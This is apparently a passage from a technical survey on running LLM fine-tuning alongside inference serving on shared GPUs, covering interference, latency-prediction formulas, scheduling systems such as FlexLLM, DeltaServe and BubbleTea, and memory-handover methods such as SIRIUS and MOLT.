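NVLink keeps exchanges between GPUs off the PCIe path, but two jobs that span the same GPUs still share those GPUs' NVLink connections. LoRA fine-tuning should add little traffic if each GPU holds a whole copy of the model, because the GPUs then exchange gradients only for the small adapter. A fine-tuning job that splits the model across GPUs is more likely to interfere with serving because, like serving, it exchanges partial results at every layer.

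### CPU time and host memory

Serving uses the CPUs before and during every request to convert the prompt's text into tokens, decide which requests to batch, and launch kernels on each GPU. The GPUs sit idle if the CPUs can't do this work fast enough.

Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how a shortage of CPU cores slows inference in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*. On servers with four or eight GPUs, they sent a stream of long requests to a serving program and timed a separate test request, while varying the number of CPU cores. With only one more core than GPUs, some test requests hit the 200-second timeout. In the other cases, the first token arrived 1.47 to 7.11 times sooner with ample cores.

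The delay arose because GPUs running one model together have to wait for the slowest one at every exchange of results. If the CPU launches a kernel one millisecond late on one GPU, all the others lose that millisecond too. With 6 CPU cores instead of 32, the arithmetic kernels took the same time to within 1%, but the exchanges took 3.47 times as long.

The study did not run a training job alongside inference. All the competing load came from other requests to the same serving program. A fine-tuning job would add at least one process per GPU to launch kernels, and usually more to prepare training data. It could plausibly cause the same delays, but the size of the effect is unknown. The risk also depends on the machine. Chung and colleagues saw a risk of slowdown below four to eight cores per GPU. A DGX H100 has 14, while cloud customers often get only three to six virtual CPUs per GPU. Adding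 cores is a cheap remedy, since the researchers estimate that another 16 virtual CPUs would add about 1.5% to the price of an eight-GPU cloud server.

On a machine with 2 TB of host memory, memory bandwidth is a more likely bottleneck than capacity. Each CPU has its own attached memory, so Darzi and colleagues avoided placing a latency-sensitive job next to memory that was busy with disk traffic.

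### Why average utilization is a poor guide

An operator can measure a job's utilization, the share of a resource it uses, while the job runs alone, but interference depends on both jobs and on which of their kernels overlap.

Suppose decode uses a steady 85% of memory bandwidth and fine-tuning averages 15%, for a total of exactly 100%. Decode can still slow down if fine-tuning's demand varies. To average 15%, fine-tuning might need only 5% of the bandwidth for three-quarters of its running time, when it multiplies matrices, and 45% for the remaining quarter, when it does simpler operations on large arrays. During that quarter, total demand is 130% and decode takes 30% longer. A token that takes 32 milliseconds alone would then take almost 42, which misses a 40-millisecond target.

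Two jobs can be a bad match even when their average resource use is complementary. *ROOMIE* (Faye, Faticanti and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule from an earlier system that pairs compute-heavy models with memory-heavy ones. On a small edge device, the rule paired two image models. One model's time rose from 0.50 to 1.03 milliseconds and the other's from 67 to 333, so both missed their targets of twice the solo time. Pairing the slower model with a more balanced one reduced its time to 200 milliseconds, which was still too slow, and barely affected the new partner. These were small models on weak hardware, but running compute-heavy fine-tuning beside memory-heavy decode relies on the same reasoning.

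Utilization metrics can also mislead. The utilization figure in NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool is the percentage of time in which at least one kernel is running, however little of the GPU it uses. Counting warps is better but still unreliable, because a few warps with enough independent arithmetic can keep an SM busy. Elvinger and colleagues ran two copies of an arithmetic kernel together on an H100. Each copy filled only 6.25% of the warp places but took 1.73 times as long as it did alone. So the 1,024 warps in the decode example don't prove that three-quarters of the GPU's compute is free.

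A kernel's bandwidth use, even when measured exactly, doesn't show how well it tolerates delay. Strati and colleagues ran two kernels with similar bandwidth needs alongside the same memory-heavy neighbor. One took 1.3 times as long and the other twice as long. The first had more work it could do while waiting for data.

### Predicting the slowdown

If average use is a poor guide, an operator can measure the two jobs together and fit a formula. Xu and colleagues do this in two steps. They first estimate how long a decode step takes without a neighbor, for a given share of the SMs:

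T = c + b·n + k·n·s

Here n is the number of requests in the batch, s is their length in tokens, and c, b and k are constants fitted to measurements. The second step multiplies T by a factor that depends on how the jobs divide the SMs:

T_shared = T × (p·S₁ + q·S₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the shares of SMs that inference and fine-tuning receive, and p and q are two more fitted constants. The share of SMs stands in for bandwidth because a fine-tuning job with more SMs also reads and writes more data.

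The formula's average error was below 2% when decode ran alone and below 5% when it ran alongside fine-tuning. The measurements took about an hour, and each prediction takes five microseconds. The formula works because the fine-tuning job uses a fixed batch size, which keeps its load on the GPU fairly constant. Training examples of very different lengths would make the load less regular and prediction harder.

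*Parallax*, a prediction framework for training beside inference by Hu, Wang and colleagues, covers time slicing and MPS, the two most common ways of sharing a GPU. For time slicing, it simulates how the two jobs' operations alternate and adds the overhead of each switch. For MPS, it first predicts the jobs' combined use of each resource, then how much contention for memory bandwidth and cache will slow them down. The average prediction error was 4.33% for time slicing and 6.12% for MPS. Both figures average over training and inference, so the error for inference alone could be higher.

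Strati and colleagues predict the slowdown of individual kernels, which is harder. For kernels on separate SMs of an H100, the median error was 5% and the 95th percentile was 23%. When kernels could share SMs, the figures were 8% and 48%. Two older predictors had median errors of 169% and 286% with shared SMs, mainly because they didn't model which blocks would run on which SM. Their method needs retraining for each type of GPU and doesn't account for power throttling, in which a GPU lowers its clock speed to stay within its power limit. They found throttling relatively infrequent, though this varied between systems.

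With an average error of 5%, a predicted latency of 39 milliseconds could turn out to be about 41 and miss a 40-millisecond target. Latency also varies more when the GPU is shared. In *UniPipe*, Mobin, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran fine-tuning beside a small model for reconstructing X-ray images on an edge GPU. Average latency roughly doubled and fluctuated so much that they considered it hard to plan for deadlines. An operator who relies on predictions therefore needs a safety margin, which reduces the capacity left for fine-tuning.

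### A hard case: two jobs that each use half

Serving can miss its latency target even if it and fine-tuning each use half of every GPU resource on average, because the GPU doesn't normally interrupt a running kernel to make room for a more urgent one.

A decode step that takes 25 milliseconds alone might consist of 200 kernels, each of which needs the result of the one before. Suppose the fine-tuning job fills all the SMs half the time and leaves them idle the other half. Some decode kernels start immediately, while others wait for fine-tuning's thread blocks to finish. If the wait averages only 0.1 milliseconds across all 200 kernels, it adds 20 milliseconds to the step, which then takes 45 milliseconds and misses a 40-millisecond target.

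Launch order makes contention worse. Strati and colleagues found that when two kernels have equal priority, an NVIDIA GPU places all the blocks of the first kernel before any block of the second. A fine-tuning kernel that is launched first and has more blocks than the GPU can hold at once therefore delays decode until the kernel's last group of blocks is running. Giving decode a higher priority lets its waiting blocks go first when space becomes free, but doesn't remove the blocks already on the SMs. Time slicing interrupts kernels, but only when a turn ends, which may be long after a request becomes urgent. Splitting fine-tuning into shorter kernels would shorten the waits, even if its average use of every resource stayed at half.

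## Scheduling compute so that fine-tuning fills idle time

Serving leaves idle gaps of very different lengths. Traffic may be low all night, a pause between bursts may last seconds, and one GPU may wait a tenth of a millisecond for another in the middle of a layer. A scheduler can fill a gap only with fine-tuning work that is short enough, because a kernel normally runs to completion once it starts. Researchers have therefore cut the work into smaller and smaller pieces, from whole jobs down to chunks of 50 microseconds. Smaller pieces fit more gaps and delay requests less, but they require deeper changes to the training software.

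### Whole jobs and whole training steps

The coarsest method gives inference and fine-tuning separate servers and changes the split as load changes. Li and colleagues tried this with Llama-8B on four servers with eight A100s in total. With two servers for each job, average GPU utilization was 14% for inference and 29% for fine-tuning. When the split changed with the request rate, the overall average was only 26%.

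Their own system, LeMix, runs both kinds of work on every server. It assigns one task at a time, either a forward pass for some requests or a forward and backward pass for some training examples. Before it assigns a task, it predicts how long the task would take on each server, how much idle time would result, and whether requests there would still be answered in time. It estimates running time as

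T = η × C × ℓ²

where C is the number of examples in the batch, ℓ is their length, and η is a constant measured for each type of GPU, with separate values for forward and backward passes. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the estimate. Throughput was up to 3.53 times that of separate servers.

Unlike the other systems in this section, LeMix trains the same model that is answering requests, so each training step can improve later answers. A company that tests every model version before release couldn't use it this way, because the model changes while it is in service.

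*FlexLLM* (Oliaro, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a full fine-tuning step takes several seconds, while a serving step should take tens of milliseconds. If the two alternated, nearly every request would miss its latency target. When the researchers ran 128 serving steps for each fine-tuning step, requests met their targets about as often as under FlexLLM's finer scheduling, but fine-tuning was 1.2 to 1.8 times slower.

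### Single operations

Orion (2024), by Strati, Ma and Klimovic, schedules individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication. It intercepts the operations that each program submits to the GPU and releases a low-priority one when earlier measurements suggest it won't slow the high-priority job much. This can happen, for example, when one needs compute and the other needs memory bandwidth.

Xu and colleagues object that earlier schedulers for jobs running side by side, including Orion, either treat contention as tolerable or rely on measurements made in advance. In language-model serving, batch size and request length change constantly, so two jobs that ran well together a second ago may no longer do so.

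### Serving iterations

A serving iteration is one pass of the current batch through the model. Before each iteration, serving software already chooses which requests to include, and this choice is a convenient point to add fine-tuning work.

LLMStation, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Multiplexing in Tuning and Serving Large Language Models*, describe, does this in four steps:

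1. It modifies autograd, the part of the training software that computes the backward pass, so that a training step becomes a series of tasks, each about one layer long, that can pause in between.
2. Before a decode iteration, the scheduler looks up how long batches of that shape have taken.
3. If there is time left before the latency target, it runs fine-tuning work alongside decode, and can put both in one batch.
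4. When no requests are waiting, fine-tuning has the GPU to itself.

He and colleagues report 1.38 to 14.77 times the throughput of earlier systems while meeting latency targets. That range is too wide for an operator to know what to expect. The released code, llm-db's *llmstation*, runs on two GPUs with 24 GB of memory each.

A later test on larger hardware was less favorable. *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMStation with Llama-3-8B on four A100s. Every request met its target during short artificial bursts of traffic, but only 85% did when the researchers replayed 20 minutes of traffic from a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix. They also point out a weakness in LLMStation's stored timings, which don't distinguish iterations that use a CUDA graph (a recorded series of kernel launches that the CPU can start with a single command) from those that don't.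 For small batches, an iteration without a graph can take nearly ten times as long.

Harli, the system by Xu and colleagues, also makes a scheduling decision once per iteration, but it adjusts how many SMs fine-tuning gets. It runs only on decode GPUs, while other GPUs handle prefill. At the start of each decode step, it uses the formula from the previous section to predict the next token's latency under different divisions of the SMs. It chooses the division that gives fine-tuning the most throughput while keeping latency within the target, and enforces it with green contexts.

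Suppose the target is 40 milliseconds, and the predictions are 33, 38 and 44 milliseconds for fine-tuning shares of 20%, 40% and 60% of the SMs. Harli would choose 40%. If more requests arrive and the predictions rise to 37, 42 and 49 milliseconds, it would cut that share to 20% after the current token is finished.

With Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Harli fine-tuned 46% faster on average than existing systems, and up to 92% faster, while decode met its target. The 92% gain is close to the best result from a preliminary test with a single layer and a hand-tuned division of SMs, in which sharing two GPUs between the jobs gave up to 101% more fine-tuning throughput than giving each job its own GPU.

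### Tokens and training examples

FlexLLM divides a training example into groups of tokens and adds as many to each iteration as will fit. The scheduler first selects the inference tokens, c in number. It then finds the largest number of fine-tuning tokens s for which

f(c, s) ≤ latency target

where f is the predicted time of the iteration, based on measurements made in advance.

In FlexLLM's forward pass, fine-tuning tokens go through the same kernels as users' tokens, so the GPU reads the weights once for both. FlexLLM stores the keys, values and queries of each group of fine-tuning tokens so that the next group can continue from them.

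The backward pass is harder to split, because every token affects the predictions for later tokens. FlexLLM goes through the layers in reverse and, within each layer, through the text from end to beginning. Each group of tokens adds its contribution to the gradients for the keys and values of all earlier tokens. By the time FlexLLM reaches a token, that token's gradient is complete, so the result is the same as processing the whole example at once. The backward pass runs in its own stream alongside inference.

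Oliaro and colleagues compared FlexLLM with a setup that used separate GPUs, three-quarters of them for serving and one-quarter for fine-tuning. Both kept at least 90% of requests within their targets at 20 requests per second. At that load, FlexLLM fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model at 7,200 tokens per second, compared with 3,800 on separate GPUs. For a 32-billion-parameter model, FlexLLM reached 2,200 tokens per second, compared with 500. In the 2026 conference version, Oliaro and colleagues report an overall gain of 1.9 to 4.8 times under heavy load and 2.5 to 6.8 times under light load.

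The FlexLLM paper also states that the system preserves over 76% of peak fine-tuning progress at peak demand. Its throughput figures support this only for the smallest model, which kept 77% of its light-load fine-tuning speed. The 14-billion-parameter model kept about 59% and the largest about 69%.

DeltaServe admits whole training examples. Its main difference from FlexLLM, which is a serving system of its own, is that Chen and colleagues designed it to be added to existing serving software, including the widely used vLLM and SGLang. It submits each training example to that software as a request that has a prompt but needs no answer. The example joins the next batch, and DeltaServe saves the inputs to all layers, which take about 0.25 MB per token for an 8-billion-parameter model.

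A second process runs under MPS, uses the same copy of the weights, and does the backward pass from these saved inputs. It checks a flag after every layer. When a new prompt needs prefill, the serving process clears the flag and the backward pass stops within one layer. The backward pass continues during decode, which leaves more compute free.

One drawback of this design is that a batch with a training example in it can't use a CUDA graph, so the scheduler has to allow for a slower iteration. On the Nutanix traffic, DeltaServe still met every latency target and fine-tuned 2.9 times as fast as LLMStation. It was also about 40% faster than an arrangement with three GPUs for serving and one for fine-tuning.

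### One scheduling decision in numbers

Suppose an H100 serves Llama-3.1-8B with a target of 100 milliseconds per token. If the scheduler predicts that the next iteration will take 60 milliseconds with users' requests alone, 40 milliseconds are left for fine-tuning.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ConServe*, measured 51 milliseconds for the prefill of 2,048 tokens with this model and GPU, or about 0.025 milliseconds per token. The forward pass of fine-tuning does the same computation as prefill, so the number of fine-tuning tokens that fit is roughly

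40 / 0.025 = 1,600

provided there is memory for their activations. FlexLLM could take exactly 1,600 tokens from a long text. DeltaServe takes whole examples, shortest first. If examples of 500, 700 and 900 tokens are waiting, it admits the first two and leaves room for 400 tokens unused.

A request that is waiting for its first token can tighten the limit. If its target is 400 milliseconds and it has already waited 320, the iteration has to finish within 80. Only 20 of those are left for fine-tuning, enough for 800 tokens, so DeltaServe would admit only the 500-token example. Once the request has waited 340 milliseconds, no fine-tuning fits.

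The cost per token also depends on how much text comes before it. In the same measurements, 2,048 tokens took 124 milliseconds when they followed 40,000 earlier ones. At that rate, 1,600 tokens would take 97 milliseconds and the iteration 157, far over the target. Qiao and colleagues therefore predict the time for P new tokens and C earlier ones as

T = k₁P + k₂P(P + C) + k₃P + k₄(P + C) + k₅

The terms stand for the ordinary matrix multiplications, attention, exchanges between GPUs, reads from memory, and a fixed overhead. The attention term is why long texts are slow to process.

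This formula's prediction error is below 4%. To allow for an error of that size, a scheduler might aim for 96 milliseconds instead of 100. It would then admit 1,440 tokens, so a 4% safety margin reduces the fine-tuning work by 10%. These figures exclude the backward pass, which needs its own GPU time.

### Chunks inside a layer

Many of the largest language models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The experts usually don't fit on one GPU, so operators spread them over several. If the router sends more tokens to one GPU's experts, the other GPUs finish early and wait. Balmau, Banka and colleagues (2026) call these waits bubbles in *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning*. Even with load-balancing software, bubbles took up 8 to 13% of prefill time.

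A scheduler that sets one budget per iteration can't use bubbles, the idle time on GPUs waiting for the busiest one. The iteration runs at the pace of its busiest GPU, so it appears to have no time left. In a simulation based on recorded traffic, a planner that knew the exact average bubble in every layer but gave all GPUs the same budget filled about 1% of the bubble time. A planner with a separate estimate for each GPU filled 43 to 45%.

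The researchers' system, BubbleTea, makes its estimate as soon as the router has assigned the tokens, before the experts start work. A GPU processes each expert's tokens in tiles, which are blocks of fixed size that take about the same time. BubbleTea counts the tiles on every GPU and predicts

bubble = α × (tiles on the busiest GPU − tiles on this GPU)

where α is the time for one tile. If a tile takes 20 microseconds and one GPU has 30 tiles while the busiest has 40, the first will wait about 200 microseconds.

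Before serving starts, a compiler derives the backward pass from the model to be served and splits it into chunks that each run for at most 50 microseconds. When a GPU finishes computing its experts, BubbleTea opens a gate and the waiting chunks run one after another. It closes the gate 60 microseconds before the predicted end of the bubble, because a running chunk can't be interrupted. In the example, the gate closes after 140 microseconds, so three chunks can start, at 0, 50 and 100 microseconds. The last one ends 50 microseconds before the busiest GPU finishes.

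The median prediction error was 8.9 microseconds, about 7% of the median bubble. For prompts under 4,000 tokens, the overhead of filling bubbles exceeded the gain, and in decode the median bubble lasted only 5 to 25 microseconds. Much of BubbleTea's advantage comes from also running its chunks during decode and idle periods. With 8,000-token prompts, using small chunks in those periods gave 36 to 60% more fine-tuning throughput than scheduling by iteration. Filling the bubbles as well added 24 to 27% at medium and high load but reduced throughput by 3% at low load.

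Protecting inference users from delays takes up much of the capacity that fine-tuning could use. In one test at high load, fine-tuning ran on every GPU without the limits that protect those users. It processed 2.11 examples per second, but the 90th-percentile time to the first token rose to five times its normal value. With all the limits in place, that latency rose by only 1%, and fine-tuning processed 1.00 example per second, compared with 0.73 when it didn't use the idle gaps (bubbles).

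Balmau and colleagues tested three mixture-of-experts models on four A100s, in 63 combinations of model, prompt length and load. BubbleTea kept 90th-percentile latency for both the first token and later tokens within 10% of serving alone in 50 of the 63 combinations. LLMStation did so in 44. An ordinary training program running under MPS without coordination did so in 22, even with a limit of 40% of the SMs. On a replayed trace of production traffic, the ordinary training program raised the 90th-percentile time to the first token by 18%, while BubbleTea raised it by less than 3%.

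BubbleTea also fine-tuned 1.9 to 6.2 times as fast as LLMStation, but LLMStation couldn't use its method of combining both jobs in one batch, which doesn't support experts spread over several GPUs. The researchers had to run its training separately instead. The ordinary trainer was 14 times slower than BubbleTea on the replayed traffic, partly because it launched so many small kernels. That difference reflects the trainer's inefficiency as well as the benefit of scheduling.

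### Is offline inference a better filler?

Qiao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is poorly suited to filling idle GPU time. Earlier systems typically ran it in its own container or virtual machine, so switching between tasks takes seconds to minutes, and a burst of requests may be over by then. They propose offline inference instead, which handles requests that can wait for hours, such as summarizing a large set of documents. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell this service at a lower price, with answers within 24 hours. Offline requests use the model that is already loaded, and the scheduler can pause them at any time.

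The objection holds for a fine-tuning program that has to load its own copy of the model each time it runs, but not for FlexLLM, DeltaServe or BubbleTea, which train on the weights already loaded for serving. Balmau and colleagues answer the objection this way. DeltaServe and BubbleTea run fine-tuning in a separate process, yet they can pause it within one layer or one chunk. A separate process therefore need not be slow if it stays in memory and shares the weights.

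Offline inference also needs no backward pass and loses less work than fine-tuning when interrupted. ConServe, built by Qiao and colleagues, continually copies the KV cache of offline requests to host memory, so a paused request can resume where it stopped. By contrast, if a user's request interrupts a forward pass that contains only training examples, DeltaServe discards the partial results and restarts those examples later.

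But offline inference needs careful scheduling too. When Qiao and colleagues added offline requests to vLLM with simple priorities, the 99th-percentile time to the first token rose 3.6-fold and the time per later token threefold. ConServe fixes this with much the same methods as the fine-tuning systems. It predicts how long each iteration will take, admits only the tokens that fit, and checks between layers whether to stop offline work. It can stop that work within 13 milliseconds. With a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s, it met its latency targets and reached 78% of the offline throughput of a scheduler that never interrupts offline work. The choice between fine-tuning and offline inference to fill idle time therefore depends mostly on which work the operator has waiting.

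### Small models, few GPUs and replayed traffic

The table lists the conditions under which researchers tested each system.

| System | Unit of fine-tuning work | Models | GPUs | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeMix | Forward and backward pass for one batch | Three GPT and three Llama models | A6000s and A100s | Synthetic and replayed |
| LLMStation, as tested by Chen and colleagues | Task of about one layer | Llama-3-8B | Four 40 GB A100s | Synthetic and replayed |
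| Harli | Share of SMs, reset between tokens | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Ada 6000 (preliminary measurements) | Replayed |
| FlexLLM | Group of tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-14B and 32B | 4, 8 and 16 A100s | Sampled prompts with recorded arrival times |
| DeltaServe | Whole example forward, one layer at a time backward | Llama-3-8B | Four 40 GB A100s, one RTX 5090 | Synthetic and replayed |
| BubbleTea | Chunk of up to 50 microseconds | Qwen3-30B-A3B and two smaller mixture-of-experts models | Four 80 GB A100s | Synthetic and replayed |

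The reported gains don't show which system is best, because each team chose its own baseline. Harli's gain of 46% and FlexLLM's of 1.9 to 4.8 times were measured with different models and traffic, against different baselines. BubbleTea and DeltaServe were both compared with LLMStation but not with each other, and two researchers, Balmau and Jiaxuan Chen, worked on both. Balmau and colleagues left FlexLLM and DeltaServe out of the BubbleTea tests because they expected both systems to fit in almost no fine-tuning during long prefills. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

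The Nutanix traffic comes from a real service whose load averaged about 60% of capacity, which supports the case that there is idle time to fill. However, Chen and colleagues replayed the traffic on their own servers, and a replay can't show how users would react to slower answers or how the system would cope with software updates and failed GPUs.

Among the models whose size the table gives, the largest that any of these teams fine-tuned alongside serving has 32 billion parameters, with each copy spread over four GPUs. Larger models need more GPUs per copy, and when fine-tuning delays one GPU, the others have to wait for it. A prediction error that does little harm on one GPU could therefore do more on eight, and these tests don't show how much more.

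## Moving GPU memory between fine-tuning and serving

A scheduler that pauses fine-tuning during a burst of requests frees SMs but no memory, because the paused job's saved activations stay on the GPU. A new request needs room in the KV cache, so it can wait for seconds even while the fine-tuning job is paused. A running request can also stall if there is no room for its next tokens.

Yang and colleagues tested LLMStation, which schedules computation for fine-tuning and inference but leaves fine-tuning's memory in place. With models of 24 and 70 billion parameters, at most 5.0% of requests met their latency targets. On one H100, the median time to the first token was 18.7 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds under MOLT, the researchers' own system, which also moves memory between the jobs. LLMStation did much better in the Nutanix test, where it met 85% of targets with an 8-billion-parameter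 model that left a larger share of each GPU free.

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when offline inference filled the idle time. They replayed ten pairs of jobs sampled from production. Even when they paused the offline job's computation almost instantly, leaving its memory in place significantly delayed the first token in four of the ten pairs.

The remedy is memory handover, which means moving GPU memory from one running job to another without restarting either.

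### Addresses and pages

Moving memory between fine-tuning and serving relies on separating a program's memory addresses from the physical memory behind them. Xing and colleagues explain that CUDA's virtual memory functions let a program reserve a range of addresses first and map physical pages to it later, in units of about 2 MB. This suits the KV cache, because attention kernels are written to read each layer's cache from one unbroken range of addresses. The program can add or remove physical pages without changing that range.

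In *Elastic KV Cache for LLM Serving*, Sivashanmugam (2026) resized the KV cache of a running server on an A100. Adding 3 GiB took 24 milliseconds, and removing it took 4. The memory came from a reserve that vLLM sets aside at startup for the activations of its largest prefill. The reserve looks free during decode, but when Sivashanmugam gave it to the KV cache permanently, the server ran out of memory at the first large prefill. An operator measuring idle memory for fine-tuning should therefore not count this reserve.

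Temporarily lending out the reserve worked, but processing prompts in smaller pieces was simpler and left more room for the KV cache. With pieces of 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768, the server needed a smaller reserve, and the cache had room for 375,000 tokens, compared with 364,000 under the lending scheme. The median time to the first token was only about 1% longer. It makes sense to try such settings before installing a handover system, although they can't free the memory that a fine-tuning step holds.

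### SIRIUS: stop the step and shrink the batch

*Colocating ML Inference and Training with Fast GPU Memory Handover* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes SIRIUS, which frees memory by reducing the training batch size, the number of examples processed together. Most of a training job's memory can grow and shrink with batch size. For one image model with a batch of 80, the intermediate results, which scale this way, made up 91% of the total. But waiting for the current batch to finish and then reallocating its memory takes about 250 milliseconds, which is too long for services that have to answer within 100.

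SIRIUS avoids the wait by abandoning the batch. Computing gradients takes more than 95% of a training step and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the program can safely throw this work away. Updating the parameters has to run to the end, but takes only about 10 milliseconds. A handover has four stages:

1. The serving process requests a certain amount of memory. If training is updating parameters, SIRIUS lets the update finish.
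2. Otherwise, SIRIUS stops launching training kernels. It normally keeps most of them in a queue on the CPU, so only a few are already on the GPU, and it waits for those to finish.
3. It discards the queue and releases the step's intermediate results.
4. It gives the freed pages to serving and restarts training on the same examples with a smaller batch.

Each update still uses the same amount of data when the batch shrinks, because SIRIUS adds up the gradients from several small batches before it updates the parameters, a method called gradient accumulation. A batch of 72 examples can run all at once or as four batches of 18. In a test with an image model, training with changing batch sizes took an average of 210.6 passes through the data to reach 75% accuracy, compared with 206.2 for a fixed size.

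Serving can't safely take memory as soon as training releases it. PyTorch, which runs the training, releases memory once the CPU has launched the kernel that uses it. This is safe within one job, because later kernels wait for earlier ones to finish, but a second job could start writing to that memory while the training kernel was still using it. SIRIUS keeps all memory in a shared pool and leaves released pages with training until a handover, when no training kernel is running. It also fills pages with zeros before transferring them.

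When SIRIUS stops a training step running on several GPUs, one GPU may already have started a gradient exchange that another will never join. The first GPU would then wait forever, so SIRIUS sets a flag that makes the exchange exit and then resets the counters that synchronize the GPUs. This avoids closing and reopening the connections between them, which would take hundreds of milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues compared SIRIUS with four alternatives on a 16 GB V100: switching the whole GPU between jobs, two fixed divisions of memory, and swapping data to host memory. On average, SIRIUS raised the share of requests that met their targets by 57 percentage points and trained 2.2 times as fast. Training was faster with memory divided equally than with SIRIUS, but only 25% of requests then met their targets under heavy traffic. SIRIUS freed training memory in less than 5 milliseconds on average,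 and abandoned batches wasted 1.4% of the computing time.

Because most of these tests served dozens of small models from one GPU, much of the memory that moved had belonged to models receiving no requests. In the only test with a large language model, Llama2-13B answered requests on an 80 GB A100 while a separate 0.5-billion-parameter model trained. SIRIUS met the latency targets 89% as often as serving alone for the first token and 91% as often for later tokens, which is a noticeable loss for a service with strict targets.

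### One example or none

The least memory SIRIUS can reclaim is the amount used by one training example, which is a lot for a large language model. Yang and colleagues' LoRA step with one example uses 15.8 GiB, which fits in the 20 to 31 GiB that was idle on their H100. A second example would share the 0.4 GiB of adapter state and add about 15.4 GiB, bringing the total to 31.2 GiB, slightly more than the GPU ever had free. The batch size can therefore only be one or zero.

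Suppose 20 GiB is idle and training takes 15.8 GiB of it. If the KV cache then grows by 5 GiB, SIRIUS has to discard the training step, and training can't restart because only 15 GiB is still free. Shorter training examples need less memory, but the operator doesn't always control their length.

### MOLT: take back one activation at a time

MOLT reclaims individual saved activations and lets the training step continue. If the backward pass needs a reclaimed activation, MOLT recomputes it from earlier results. Training programs have long used this method, called activation checkpointing, to save memory, but they choose which activations to keep before training starts, while MOLT changes the selection during a step.

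It divides GPU memory into two pools. One is reserved for the model's weights, the adapter and its optimizer state, and temporary working memory. The KV cache and the saved activations share the other. Each activation has a slot, a fixed range of addresses, which is backed when physical pages are mapped to it. For every slot, a table records whether it is backed, how much compute it takes to recompute the activation, and whether a kernel launched by the CPU may still use the slot.

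Suppose a model has 40 layers, the GPU is working on layer 10 of the forward pass, and the CPU has already launched the kernels up to layer 14. The KV cache now needs 128 MiB more than the shared pool has free.

1. The serving process requests 128 MiB.
2. MOLT stops launching training kernels for a moment. The GPU carries on with those it already has.
3. MOLT protects the slots of layers 9 to 14. Layer 9 is included because the first kernels of layer 10 read its output.
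4. From the other slots, it selects those whose activations are cheapest to recompute and removes their pages until it has 128 MiB.
5. Training launches resume, and the serving process fills the pages with zeros and adds them to the KV cache.

Some of the selected slots may belong to layers 1 to 8, whose activations are now lost. Others may belong to layers 15 to 40 and are still empty. MOLT checks the table before each kernel that produces or uses a saved activation. If a slot has no pages during the forward pass, MOLT puts the activation in temporary memory and discards it after its last use in that pass. MOLT recomputes any missing activations during the backward pass.

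MOLT never takes the memory holding a layer's input, because it needs that input to recompute the layer's other activations. It returns free pages to training only at the start of the next step, beginning with the slots whose activations take the most work to recompute.

### Work already launched, and several GPUs

The protection in stage 3 is necessary because the CPU launches kernels much faster than the GPU runs them. If MOLT removed pages that a launched kernel was about to use, the training step would crash with a memory fault. But the further ahead the CPU runs, the more slots MOLT has to protect and the less memory it can reclaim. With a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s, the CPU sometimes got so far ahead that every layer was protected.

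MOLT therefore limits the number of operations waiting in the queue. With a limit of 128 on those four GPUs, at most 7.5% of the layers needed protection, and training speed stayed within 5% of normal. If the limit is too low, the GPU runs out of work. With four operations in the queue, a step took 13 to 25% longer, depending on the set-up.

When a model is split across several GPUs, all of them must give up the same slots. If one GPU recomputed an activation while another read it from memory, they would run different operations and their exchanges of partial results would no longer match.

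The GPUs stay nearly aligned, but the CPU processes that launch their kernels may not. All the GPUs might be running layer 3 while one process has launched kernels up to layer 4, another up to layer 5 and a third up to layer 6. MOLT then protects layers 2 to 6 on every GPU. Each process writes its range to shared memory and applies the same selection rule to the combined range, so they all choose the same slots.

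All this coordination takes little time. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 99% of handovers delivered the memory within 1.6 milliseconds.

### What finer steps gained

Yang and colleagues replayed recorded arrival times from BurstGPT on four set-ups. A request met the target if its time to the first token and its time per later token were each at most three times the average for serving alone. The table gives the share of requests that met the target, followed by fine-tuning throughput in tokens per second.

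| Model and GPUs | LLMStation (compute sharing only) | LLMStation with SIRIUS | MOLT, handover only between steps | MOLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24B, one H100 | 0.0%, 285 | 99.2%, 128 | 69.0%, 213 | 99.7%, 243 |
| 24B, two H100s | 5.0%, 606 | 95.5%, 243 | 77.1%, 509 | 100.0%, 558 |
| 70B, four H100s | 2.8%, 84 | 100.0%, 19 | 74.3%, 65 | 99.7%, 65 |
| 70B, one B200 | 0.0%, 76 | 99.7%, 43 | 74.3%, 70 | 100.0%, 90 |

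MOLT met at least 99.7% of targets and completed 1.9 to 3.3 times as much fine-tuning as the version with SIRIUS. A variant that moved memory only between steps made requests wait for the current step to end. At least one request was waiting for memory in 27 to 47% of the moments sampled in that variant, compared with at most 1.4% in the full system.

Discarded work explains only part of SIRIUS's lower throughput. On one H100, SIRIUS discarded 16.7% of the steps it attempted but completed only about half as much fine-tuning as MOLT. It also left 87% of the memory available to training unused, because it returns memory to training only after free memory passes a threshold. So most of the gap probably comes from periods when training had no memory to run in, and a better threshold might narrow the gap. Yang and colleagues built this combination of LLMStation and SIRIUS themselves, so its results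 may not reflect what SIRIUS's own developers could achieve.

MOLT's extra fine-tuning slows responses to users somewhat. With the 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s, the median time per token after the first was 108 milliseconds under MOLT and 79 under SIRIUS. Both met the test's generous target, but a service with a limit of 100 milliseconds per token could not use MOLT at these settings.

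### Harli: borrow empty cache space

Harli, whose SM scheduler appears in the previous section, reclaims memory from frozen weights instead of activations. Xu and colleagues give the fine-tuning job its own copy of a model, which need not be the model serving requests.

PyTorch can't use the empty parts of the memory that serving reserves for the KV cache, so Harli replaces PyTorch's memory allocator with one that manages all GPU memory in chunks. For Llama-3-8B, a chunk is 128 MB and stores the keys and values of about 1,000 tokens. The KV cache keeps its usual addresses, and when a chunk is empty, Harli maps its physical memory to a second set of addresses that the fine-tuning job can use.

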